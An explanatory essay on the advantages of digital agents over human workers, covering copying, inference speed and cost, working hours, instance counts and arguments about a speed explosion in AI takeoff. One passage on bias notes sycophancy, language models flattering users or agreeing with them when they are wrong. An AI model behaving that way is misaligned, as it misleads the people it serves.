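# The advantages of digital agents over human workers, and what they imply for productivity and AI takeoff

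## What a digital agent is and which advantages are claimed for it

A digital agent is an AI system that runs as software on ordinary computers and pursues tasks by taking actions. Examples include a program that answers customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds, and one that spends a day rewriting another program. An employer can copy a digital agent, pause it overnight or run it at double speed, none of which is possible with a human employee. Since the 1990s, writers on AI have argued that workers with these properties would transform the economy. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen to wages if people could copy uploads, which are hypothetical digital agents made by reproducing a particular human brain in software. An older argument concerns takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. In the 1960s the statistician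 I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Both arguments depend on the claim that software has large advantages over human workers. Most of those advantages follow from how AI systems are built.

### Models, weights and instances

Nearly every current digital agent is built around a model, a program that turns inputs into outputs. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a training algorithm feeds the model an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first and longest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model by adjusting its weights further on smaller,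 selected sets of data. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running the finished model is called inference. A language model works in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. It produces one token, adds it to the text it already has, and computes the next token from the result. The text and other data the model can use at a given moment make up its context, which serves as its working memory. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software, known as scaffolding, that lets it browse the web, run programs and keep notes.

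Many copies of one model can run at the same time. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own task and context, and has no access to another instance's work unless information is passed between them. The developer pays to train the model once, whereas human education has to be repeated for each person, as with medical school for every new doctor. The developer also pays for inference every time the model runs. According to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), inference at scale can account for more than 90% of the total energy and cost.

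Digital machines store weights, context, notes and scaffolding as exact, discrete values, so a second machine can hold an identical copy. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) start from this point in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level. They write that people have the full code of an AI system and that any sufficiently powerful digital computer can run it. The system's knowledge therefore survives the machine, because the same weights will run on another one. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, called such knowledge "immortal" in a passage that appears in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024).

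Copying an agent means writing its files to another computer, and moving it means copying it and deleting the original. Pausing it means waiting to compute its next step, for any length of time. Editing it means changing its weights, usually by further training. To resume an instance exactly where it stopped, an operator needs its whole agent state, which consists of its weights, context, files and environment. The environment is the difficult part because a customer or a live website can keep changing while the agent is paused.

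Some developers already publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, copy and edit them. Bengio and colleagues warn that nobody can recall such a model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

### Three catalogues of advantages

Three lists, published over fourteen years, cover most of the advantages people have claimed for digital agents. The earliest, Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), sorts the advantages into four groups. The first is hardware, because a digital mind can run on a faster or larger computer, while nobody can drastically upgrade a human brain. Even a mind that runs only 10% faster gains more than a month a year. The second is self-improvement, which covers better algorithms, new mental modules for particular subjects, and motivation without boredom or burnout. To show how much algorithms matter,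 Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000.

Sotala's third group of advantages concerns cooperation. Copying a digital mind takes little time and costs nothing beyond the hardware to run it, whereas a child needs nine months of gestation and then two or three decades before doing productive work. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. Copies might also share skills, communicate more precisely and pursue a common goal without putting their own interests first. The last group lists human handicaps: crude heuristics, a tendency to model every mind as human, and beliefs that people hold because they are socially useful.

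The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital agents in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage available as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. For the five that concern hardware, Bostrom compared the components of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at some two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, and between processors at up to the speed of light. Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information. These figures show how far hardware could surpass the brain, but they are a poor guide to how fast a digital agent works, because producing even one token takes a very large number of elementary operations. The other five advantages concern software and are similar to Sotala's.

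Genewein and colleagues list six advantages, limited to properties that grow as computers improve. They had working language models to examine, so they could note under input speed that present models take in several books in seconds. The table shows the three lists side by side.

| Claimed advantage | Sotala | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | Serial power | Speed of elements; internal communication speed | Internal processing speed |
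| More computation at once | Parallel power | Number of elements | Internal processing speed (breadth) |
| Larger memory | Increased memory | Storage capacity | Working memory and memorisation |
| Faster input and output | Superior communication | Additional sensors | Input/output speed |
| Exact copying | Copyability | Duplicability | Lossless replication |
| Sharing what one copy learned | Transfer of skills | Memory sharing | High-bandwidth sharing of experiences |
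| Moving to other hardware | Hardware upgrades | No separate item | Substrate independence |
| Common purpose among copies | Perfect cooperation | Goal coordination | Not in the list |
| Redesign of the mind | Better algorithms; new modules | Editability; new modules and algorithms | Not in the list |
| No fatigue | Modifiable motivation | Reliability and lifespan | Not in the list |
| Fewer human biases | Human handicaps | Not in the list | Not in the list |

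All the lists include speed, capacity, memory, copying and the sharing of what one copy has learned. They differ on cooperation and redesign, but the gaps in the last column are partly due to scope, since Genewein and colleagues discuss collectives of agents and recursive self-improvement (AI helping to make more capable AI) elsewhere in their report.

Agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sotala and Bostrom were describing systems that didn't exist. Sotala considered both uploads and artificial general intelligence, which he imagined as a program that could read its own design documents and that people might deliberately build to be easy to understand. Bostrom's example of editability was adding neurons to one region of an emulated brain. Present models are neither uploads nor programs designed to be easy to understand. They are produced by training, and Bengio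 and colleagues write that their inner workings "remain poorly understood".

Some of these advantages still apply fully to present models, which can be copied, paused and moved, and can read widely and quickly. Freedom from fatigue is easier to achieve with them than Sotala expected it to be with uploads. He cited a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman to save an upload while it was rested, delete it when it tired and start again from the saved version. Operators of language models routinely do this by opening a fresh instance.

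The advantage of sharing memories applies to digital agents only in part. Bostrom warned that minds can swap memories directly only if they store them in a common format, which first-generation brain emulations would lack. Instances of one model have a common format, but this is generally not true across different models. It is also unclear how well copies would cooperate, since starting with the same weights does not by itself make them a good team.

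The claims about bias look weakest. Sotala thought that an artificial mind might never have human biases. But language models learn from human writing, and one of their known faults is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. This closely resembles the socially motivated thinking that Sotala lists as a human handicap.

### Hardware growth and modifiable minds

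Sotala found that nearly all the advantages on his list depended on how fast hardware grows and how easily minds can be modified. Speed and copying need hardware, and free copies of a worker are worth little without enough hardware to run them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, say that exact reproduction also depends on having enough hardware. They add that an agent has to pay for the hardware that gives it extra speed, at a price that rises as it nears the limits of the technology. The other advantages, including new modules, the removal of biases, perfect cooperation and the transfer of skills, need minds that someone can understand and alter.

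Developments since 2012 have supported the argument's first point. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year.

Sotala took seriously the possibility that intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, which would make improving a mind by design slow. Today's models look more like such a collection, yet developers modify them all the time by training, which changes billions of weights without anyone having to know what each one does. Sotala had allowed for something similar, a systematic search through variants in place of insight. Training makes it easy to change a model, but changing only one chosen thing about it is much harder. Digital agents already have the advantages that don't require such precise changes.

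### Disadvantages

Genewein and colleagues also name three possible disadvantages of digital agents. One is energy use, since analog computation, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, could in principle do the same work with less power. Ulmann and colleagues describe an analog design for the attention step of a language model, in which each new token draws on the record of earlier ones. Compared with graphics chips, the design would cut energy use by up to four orders of magnitude and delay by up to two, with text performance comparable to GPT-2, a 2019 model.

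Analog hardware saves energy but gives up easy copying, one of the advantages the catalogues list. Analog devices differ slightly from one to the next, so the weights a device holds deviate from the intended ones, and the network loses accuracy. Engineers must therefore train or at least fine-tune the network on the particular hardware that will run it, and perhaps again later as the values drift. Researchers call this mortal computation, in contrast to Hinton's immortal computation. Some of the energy that digital agents consume is in effect what makes them copyable.

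Another disadvantage is that a digital agent with cameras or motors must convert signals between analog and digital, because the physical world is analog. An agent that works on text and code does little of this conversion. Analog hardware has a conversion problem too, which reduces its advantage over digital hardware. When a chip passes results between analog and digital parts, the conversion can take more energy and space than the analog computation it serves. Ulmann and colleagues call this the "ADC wall", after analog-to-digital converters.

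The remaining possible disadvantage of digital agents is their fast communication. In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) defined an "embodiment factor", the ratio of computing power to communication bandwidth. He estimated that the human brain performs about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, using an admittedly rough proxy, and that people communicate at about 100 bits a second, which gives a factor of 10<sup>16</sup>. A desktop computer, with ten billion operations and a billion bits a second, had a factor of about 10. Lawrence (2026) puts communication at about 2,000 bits a minute for people and 600 billion for machines, which is 300 million times as fast.

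On this account, people can share almost nothing of what they compute, so to cooperate they must build rich models of the world and of one another. These models let a few words, or a cup of tea made at the right moment, convey a lot. A machine that can transmit everything it computes does not have this limit, so it may never form the abstractions that the limit led people to develop.

Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give models a working grasp of human abstractions, though they leave open whether that is enough. They worry that such a model might be confined to concepts people already have, and doubt that one trained only on texts from before Newton would arrive at general relativity. The same report also lists new mathematics by AI systems, including a proof of finite-time blowup for a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion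 of fluids. Such results go beyond what people had worked out, but they do not show whether a model could have invented calculus. Lawrence's argument therefore gives some reason to doubt that models can invent new concepts, but little reason to doubt that they can do other work.

### Counting the work

A catalogue of advantages cannot be added up as it stands. A simple accounting helps, in which the total work W done by a group of digital agents is

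$$W = N \times s \times h \times q$$

where N is the number of instances, s the speed of each relative to a human worker, h the hours worked relative to a human working week, and q the quality of the work, meaning the value of what an agent does relative to a person's attempt at the same steps. Copying raises N. Serial speed, the pace at which one instance gets through steps that must follow one another, raises s. Freedom from fatigue raises h, to a ceiling of 4.2 if the comparison is between all 168 hours of the week and a 40-hour job. Memory, skills and better algorithms mostly raise q.

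Suppose a company runs 100 instances around the clock, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week, at three times human speed, and their work is half as good as a person's. Their output equals that of 100 × 3 × 4.2 × 0.5 = 630 full-time employees. If their work is only a twentieth as good as a person's, the figure falls to 63, and if they cannot do the task at all, it is zero regardless of the number of instances. The formula can also overstate output because it treats the factors as independent, although more instances and faster instances compete for the same chips, and because it assumes that twice as many workers achieve twice as much.

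The factors also differ in how quickly they can change. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They reckon that an organisation that already had a capable artificial researcher could run 20 times as many instances within hours by taking chips from other uses, or within weeks by installing new ones. This example changes only N and takes q as given, and the artificial researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

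Knowing that digital agents have an advantage doesn't tell us how large it is. Software can certainly be sped up, for example, but the speedup s could be 2 or 2,000. The philosopher John Danaher made a related point in his review of Sotala's paper for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. He thought the listed advantages made a reasonably powerful case that AI could surpass people. But he thought that anyone who wanted to infer an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one, would also have to show that the advantages were of the right kind to drive it.

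## How fast digital agents can work

Bostrom compares hardware speeds and finds that a processor is ten million times as fast as a neuron. If thinking sped up by the same ratio, a digital agent would do a century of human thinking in about five minutes, though no current system comes near that speed.

The ratio misleads partly because the brain makes up for slow components by using many at once. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom notes that anything the brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential steps, but that the brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working in parallel.

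A language model also needs a lot of arithmetic for each token. It does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations per token. Bostrom's processor, doing one operation in each of its two billion cycles a second, would need about 100 seconds to write one token. AI chips are much faster because they too work in parallel. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies have used, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

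### What limits a language model's speed

With chips like these, arithmetic is rarely the slow part of writing a token. The chip also has to fetch the weights from memory, and it must fetch them again for the next token, which depends on the one before. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time t that a single chip needs for one token as

$$t = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

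where N is the number of weights, p the bytes each one occupies, B the number of bytes the memory delivers per second, b the number of requests the chip serves together, and C the operations it performs per second. The left-hand term is the time spent reading weights and the right-hand term the time spent on arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the longer of the two sets the pace.

Many large models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their weights, called the active weights, for any one token. If a model has 100 billion active weights of one byte each, and its memory delivers 50 terabytes a second (about as much as fifteen H100s together), reading those weights takes 2 milliseconds. One instance can therefore write at most 500 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is.

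When a model is spread over several chips, the chips also have to exchange results. Models compute in layers, and Erdil counts four matrix multiplications per layer that must run one after another, each requiring an exchange between chips. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 320 exchanges for every token. Each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds on H100s, so together they take at least 2.2 milliseconds, which is longer than reading the weights takes in the example. Adding the two delays lowers the limit from 500 tokens a second to about 240.

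Adding chips reduces the time spent reading the model's weights from memory but increases the time the chips spend exchanging data, so beyond a certain number of chips the model slows down, regardless of budget. In Erdil's calculations, Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, peaks at 122 tokens a second on 48 chips. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, peaks at 215 tokens a second on 14 chips.

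Increasing memory bandwidth therefore speeds up models less than proportionally. Erdil finds that doubling it cuts the time per token by 20% or less when contexts are short. Groq's chips had about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100 but ran models only two to three times as fast. Speed also falls roughly with the square root of a model's size, so a model with four times as many weights runs at about half the speed. Employers who use a larger model to get better work usually have to wait longer for it.

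Engineers can get past the 500-token limit with speculative decoding, which produces several tokens each time the weights are read. A small, fast model drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the tokens before the first rejection and replaces the rejected one. The acceptance rule gives the text the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If the small model drafts five tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, one pass yields (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>)/(1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens on average. Drafting also takes time, and Erdil estimates that the method can halve the time per token in realistic conditions.

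Another approach is to keep the weights on the chip itself. Cerebras makes processors the size of a dinner plate, each with 44 gigabytes of built-in memory, and spreads a model across several of them. This lets OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write up to 750 tokens a second, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Cerebras, 2026). *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) reported more than 1,000 tokens a second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a specialised coding model.

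Bostrom's comparison is fairer if it counts sequential steps. An 80-layer model writing 50 tokens a second performs 16,000 matrix multiplications in sequence each second, while the brain performs a hundred or so sequential steps, a ratio of about 160. This figure is only suggestive, because a matrix multiplication is very different from a neuron firing, but it is probably a better guide than Bostrom's ten million.

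### The price of speed

Once a chip has read a weight, it can use that weight to process tokens for many users. In Erdil's equation, b, the number of requests processed together, can rise until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. An H100 with one-byte weights reaches that point at about 300 requests. Below that number, serving another user costs almost nothing, so a provider that served one user at a time would pay up to 300 times as much per token.

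In practice, sharing chips slows everyone down. Each user has a separate context, and the chips must read a stored record of it for every new token. Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, takes up 244 gigabytes. A context of 100,000 tokens adds 36 gigabytes for each user, so with more than about seven such users, the contexts take longer to read than the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens also use different weights, so the chips must read more at each step. To offer higher speed, a provider has to put fewer users on each group of chips or give the same users more chips, and both raise the cost per token.

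By late 2026 customers could choose between several speeds for the same model. The table combines prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* with speeds from OpenAI's *Fast mode* and *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026).

| Mode | Model | Speed relative to standard | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished within eight hours | $24 |
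| Standard | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | $40 |
| Fast | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | Up to 2.5 | $80 |
| Ultrafast | GPT-6.2 Astra | Up to 14 on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol | $120, rising to $240 in March 2027 |

According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the faster modes use the same model in a different configuration, with the same quality.

If 750 tokens a second is 14 times standard speed, GPT-5.6 Sol normally writes about 54. Edwards gives 68 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or about 170 in fast mode. But speeds advertised as "up to" a figure are maximums. At 2.5 times standard speed, GPT-5.6 Sol would write about 134 tokens a second, but OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees only that it will exceed 80. OpenAI guarantees no speed for GPT-6 Astra.

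The premium for speed has fallen quickly. Anthropic charged customers on a waiting list six times the standard price for an early version of fast mode, which ran at 2.5 times the speed, according to Dogwiz Blog's *Fast Mode* (2026). By November the same speedup cost twice the standard price. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, running at the highest possible speed costs about three times as much per token as running as cheaply as possible. The early premium may therefore have partly reflected scarce capacity, in addition to the higher cost of running faster.

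Buyers seem to value speed highly. Erdil could match the speeds and prices that providers offered in 2024 by assuming that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of the speed at which it is generated, so doubling the speed makes each token worth about eight times as much. But the value of speed depends on whether a person is waiting for the answer. Anthropic recommends fast mode for interactive work such as live debugging, and standard speed for long tasks that an agent carries out alone.

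### Comparing agents with people

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, by a common rule of thumb, so a model at the standard speed of 54 tokens a second writes about 2,400 words a minute. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute and read at 200 to 300, the range given in AI Tools Aggregator's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark with 1000 Tokens/Second for Real-Time Coding*. The model writes about 16 times as fast as people talk and 10 times as fast as they read. At 750 tokens a second, a model writes more than 200 times as fast as people talk.

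Models read even faster than they write. Chips can process a document's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start, but must generate an answer one token at a time. This is also why providers charge less for input. For both models in the table, a million input tokens cost $8 at standard speed, a fifth of the output price.

A comparison with human work gives a much larger ratio. Someone who finishes a careful 1,000-word report in an eight-hour day averages about two words a minute, and a model at standard speed is more than a thousand times as fast. But most of that person's day went into reading, thinking and revising. A model's output also includes a good deal of such work, since current models reason by writing text that the user may never see.

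In a test by Cerebras, GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode answered the 2,500 expert-level questions of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes. If it took them one at a time, it spent an average of 16 seconds on each, enough to write 12,000 tokens before giving what was often a short answer. Claude Fable 5 needed 78 hours and 27 minutes for comparable accuracy. It took seven times as long but its output speed was one-eleventh of Ultrafast's, so the two models must have written different numbers of tokens or spent different amounts of time on other things. Tokens per second is therefore a poor measure of thought for comparing two models, and a worse one for comparing a model with a person, who does much of their thinking without words.

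Timing whole tasks would be better. The best-known figures based on how long tasks take people come from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. According to AI Directory's *METR chart AI models doubling task length every seven months*, METR times skilled people on tasks such as building a web app, then gives the same tasks to AI agents and measures how often they succeed. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. In late 2022 the best models had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and over six years the figure doubled roughly every seven months.

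A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person ten hours, but the horizon doesn't measure how fast the model works. The model might need 20 minutes for one of those tasks, or two days. In the accounting formula W = N × s × h × q, the horizon bears mainly on q, the quality of the work, and gives no value for s, the speed.

Any direct timing would also have to include the human work that follows an agent's attempt. METR's *Notes* includes a March 2026 finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written code changes that had passed automatic tests. Suppose a person needs two hours for a change, while an agent needs 5 minutes and a reviewer then spends 30 minutes on the result. If half the attempts fail review, an accepted change takes 70 minutes on average, so the work gets done only 1.7 times as fast, even though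 the agent writes 24 times as fast as the person.

On some large jobs the saving in time is much greater. Genewein and colleagues mention that Bun, a 500,000-line program, was converted from one programming language to another in under two weeks. How long such a job takes also depends on how many instances work on it and for how many hours, so it doesn't measure the speed of one instance.

### Working hours

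A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year. A digital agent that never stops works all 8,760 hours in the year, about 4.4 times as many. At human speed, it would finish a person's working year in 83 days.

The comparison probably understates the agents' advantage. Bostrom notes that brains tire after a few hours of work, so the last hours of the day are often worth less than the first. Current agents can keep working for long stretches. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can spend days on an ambiguous engineering problem. Agents also lose little time to breakdowns. The 99.9% availability that OpenAI promises for fast mode would allow about nine hours of interruption a year.

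Longer hours don't make the work cheaper, however. A customer who pays by the token pays as much for a night's output as for a day's, and an agent that runs all year uses its share of the chips all year. Some employers might prefer to let the agent wait, since OpenAI takes 40% off the standard price for background requests that it may complete at any time within eight hours. Night work is also less useful when an agent needs an answer from someone who is asleep.

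### Time spent waiting

An agent that thinks faster still has to wait for tests to run, machines to finish and people to reply. Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computers with several processors, gives the effect. If a fraction f of a job can go n times as fast and the rest can't be sped up, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

A ten-hour job might consist of six hours of thinking and four hours of waiting for tests and people. An agent that thinks 50 times as fast as a human would need only 7 minutes for the thinking, but the job would still take 4.1 hours, so the agent would finish it about 2.4 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the four hours of waiting. Most of the gain comes early, since thinking 14 times as fast already cuts the job to 4.4 hours, and going from 14 to 50 times saves only another 18 minutes.

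Cerebras found the same effect when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks such as writing legal briefs and building financial models. Ultrafast mode can generate tokens up to 14 times as fast as standard speed, but the model finished whole tasks only 5.6 times as fast. If tokens came 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time went to something other than generating tokens, such as running programs. Faster token generation alone could then make these tasks at most about nine times as fast. Cerebras sells the chips and ran the test itself. Ordinary jobs probably involve more waiting, because benchmark tasks don't require replies from colleagues or customers.

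Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but a fast agent can often change it. It can run its tests in parallel, check more of its work by reasoning before testing, or replace a slow trial with a simulation. If the agent in the example cut its waiting from four hours to one, it would finish the job in 1.1 hours, nearly nine times as fast, which faster thinking alone could not achieve. The agent could instead take the original ten hours, still spend four of them waiting, and do the equivalent of 300 hours of human thought in the other six. Sotala cites a similar reply to Amdahl by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems.

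OpenAI says its researchers commonly started a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, but with Ultrafast mode they are beginning to fit several rounds into one working day. This can work when the model's own searching and summarising took up most of the night. An experiment that trains a neural network for eight hours will still take eight hours. In OpenAI's account of how it handles system failures, the model reads logs and helps prepare a fix, but engineers still decide what to deploy.

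Another reply is that agents can do other jobs while they wait. The agent in the example thinks for 7 minutes and waits for four hours, so it could keep about 34 such jobs going at once and finish one every 7 minutes. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many software developers already run agents on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to measure how long a task takes.

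Running jobs in parallel raises total output but doesn't make any single job finish sooner, so it helps little when each job depends on the result of the previous one. It can also create a queue for human attention. If each of the 34 jobs needs an hour of someone's time, together they need 34 hours, nearly a full working week.

### The speed explosion

Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do whatever a person can do, only much faster. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, the outside world would seem very slow to such a system, which might cope partly by being very small or by living in a virtual world. At 1,000 times human speed, a ten-minute wait for a colleague's reply would feel like a week. The guide also compares one person working at ten times normal speed with ten people working in parallel. The fast person would find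 a fact online ten times as quickly as one person at normal speed, while the group would find it only a little more quickly. This is part of the reason speed may be more valuable in research than additional people.

Sotala describes a "speed explosion", in which fast digital workers design even faster computers to run on. He traces the idea to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in 1985, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996 and the philosopher David Chalmers in 2010. Suppose that digital researchers need two years to develop a computer twice as fast as the one they run on. On the new machine they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so in theory their speed becomes infinite after four years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity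 that is growing instead of staying constant as it does in exponential growth.

In 2012, Marcus Hutter, one of the report's co-authors, considered how such an explosion might look from the inside. He imagined digital minds living in a virtual world that ran on ever faster computers. Since their surroundings would speed up along with their thoughts, they might notice no change in the virtual world. The only change they would see is the physical world slowing down tremendously.

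However, computers have to be built in that physical world, and Sotala says the time this takes is one bottleneck that could stop the explosion. Suppose that every new computer takes a year to manufacture, however quickly the researchers design it. The first doubling then takes three years, the second two, the third a year and a half and the fourth a year and a quarter. The interval never falls below one year, so speed ends up doubling about once a year. That growth would be very fast, but it would be exponential, so speed would never become infinite.

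Better chips may also speed up the researchers themselves less than the argument assumes. Erdil finds that each new generation of Nvidia chips raised the speed available at a given cost by only about 25%. If each generation brings that gain instead of a doubling, the series of design times adds up to ten years, leaving out manufacturing. If each generation also takes a year to manufacture, growth settles at about 25% a year. Cerebras' chips achieved a much larger jump with a different design, but sustaining an explosion would take a series of such jumps.

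Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve well before it approaches infinity, but they think nobody yet knows when that would happen in AI research. Manufacturing seems the clearest of these frictions, because the faster researchers think, the more thinking time passes while they wait. At 1,000 times human speed, a year of manufacturing would give them a thousand years' worth of thinking time. They could use that time to improve their own software, but they would have to test the changes on the computers they already had.

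## How many copies can be run

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The files fit on an ordinary disk drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit network link in about seven minutes. But a copy can do work only while it is running, and it uses chips, memory and electricity the whole time. The supply of these limits N, the number of instances a company can put to work.

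### What an instance occupies

Instances of the same model can share one set of weights. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of the model Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights fill less than 4% of the rack's 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. Each instance also needs its own stored record of its context, which takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000.

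Adding an instance to a rack slows the others only slightly until arithmetic speed becomes the limit, as with the single chip in Erdil's equation. In the simplest version of Epoch AI's model, a rack reaches that point at about 870 instances with 8,000-token contexts, or about 130 with 25,000-token contexts.

Epoch AI adjusted its model of chip throughput to match 111 test runs on real hardware. It then applied the model to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The model estimates that these chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. At 100 tokens a second per instance, they could run 200 million instances with the shorter inputs or 5 million with the longer ones.

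Agents that work for hours build up long contexts, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to an agent workforce. It may be too low, because in this calculation the chips process the whole context again for every 1,000 tokens they write. Agents usually store the processed context and reuse it. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, stored prompts account for more than 85% of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Reusing the context saves computation, but storing it takes up memory.

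Customers pay for an instance by the token. At $40 per million output tokens, the standard price of GPT-6.2 Astra, an instance writing 54 tokens a second costs about $7.80 an hour, plus the cost of its input. The output alone costs $68,000 for a year without breaks, or about $15,600 for the 2,000 hours of a human working year.

An employer pays a person's wages too, but someone must first raise and train each person. Teaching someone a job takes years and often decades, as the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* points out, because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another. A developer can train a model once and spread the cost over every instance it runs. If training costs $500 million, each instance's share is $500,000 with a thousand instances, about twice Sotala's figure for raising an American child, and $500 with a million. Spending another $100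 million to teach the model a specialised field would then add only $100 per instance, so a company could afford to give its digital agents far more expertise than it could give a human employee.

### From a training run to a workforce

The standard argument for a large AI workforce starts from the chips that trained the model. They are still there when training ends, and training takes vastly more computation than running one instance does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a training run used 10<sup>27</sup> operations and that the finished model needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. The same amount of computation spent on inference would produce

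$$\frac{10^{27}}{2 \times 10^{11}} = 5 \times 10^{15} \text{ tokens}$$

An instance that writes 100 tokens a second writes about 3.2 billion tokens a year, so the compute used for the training run is enough to run 1.6 million instances for a year. If the training run lasted 100 days, a common length according to *Counting AGIs*, the same chips could run 5.8 million instances at once.

These inputs are invented but close to real ones. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

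The result is too high if chips do less useful arithmetic when generating text than in training. They usually do less, because they spend so much time reading memory. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) assumes that training uses 40% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, while Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for inference, so inference would be between an eighth and three-quarters as efficient as training. At a tenth, slightly below that range, the 1.6 million instance-years become 160,000. If every job also takes 100 attempts to complete, the chips deliver only 1,600 instance-years of finished work.

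In general, with C for the operations used in training, e for the efficiency of inference relative to training, F for the operations per token, v for the tokens each instance writes per second and a for the attempts per job,

$$\text{instance-years of finished work} = \frac{C \times e}{F \times v \times a \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}}$$

where the last number is the seconds in a year. Someone who is sure of C and F can still be wrong by a factor of 1,000 because of e and a.

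A company would also be unlikely to switch all its training chips to inference, since it would want to train the next model. But it could also run copies on the chips it already uses to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about 44% of its computing capacity to run models.

### Published estimates

Early estimates used versions of this calculation. In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy argued that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The number was so high largely because Karnofsky took the computing requirements from a report on hypothetical systems, which assumed far larger training runs than any so far.

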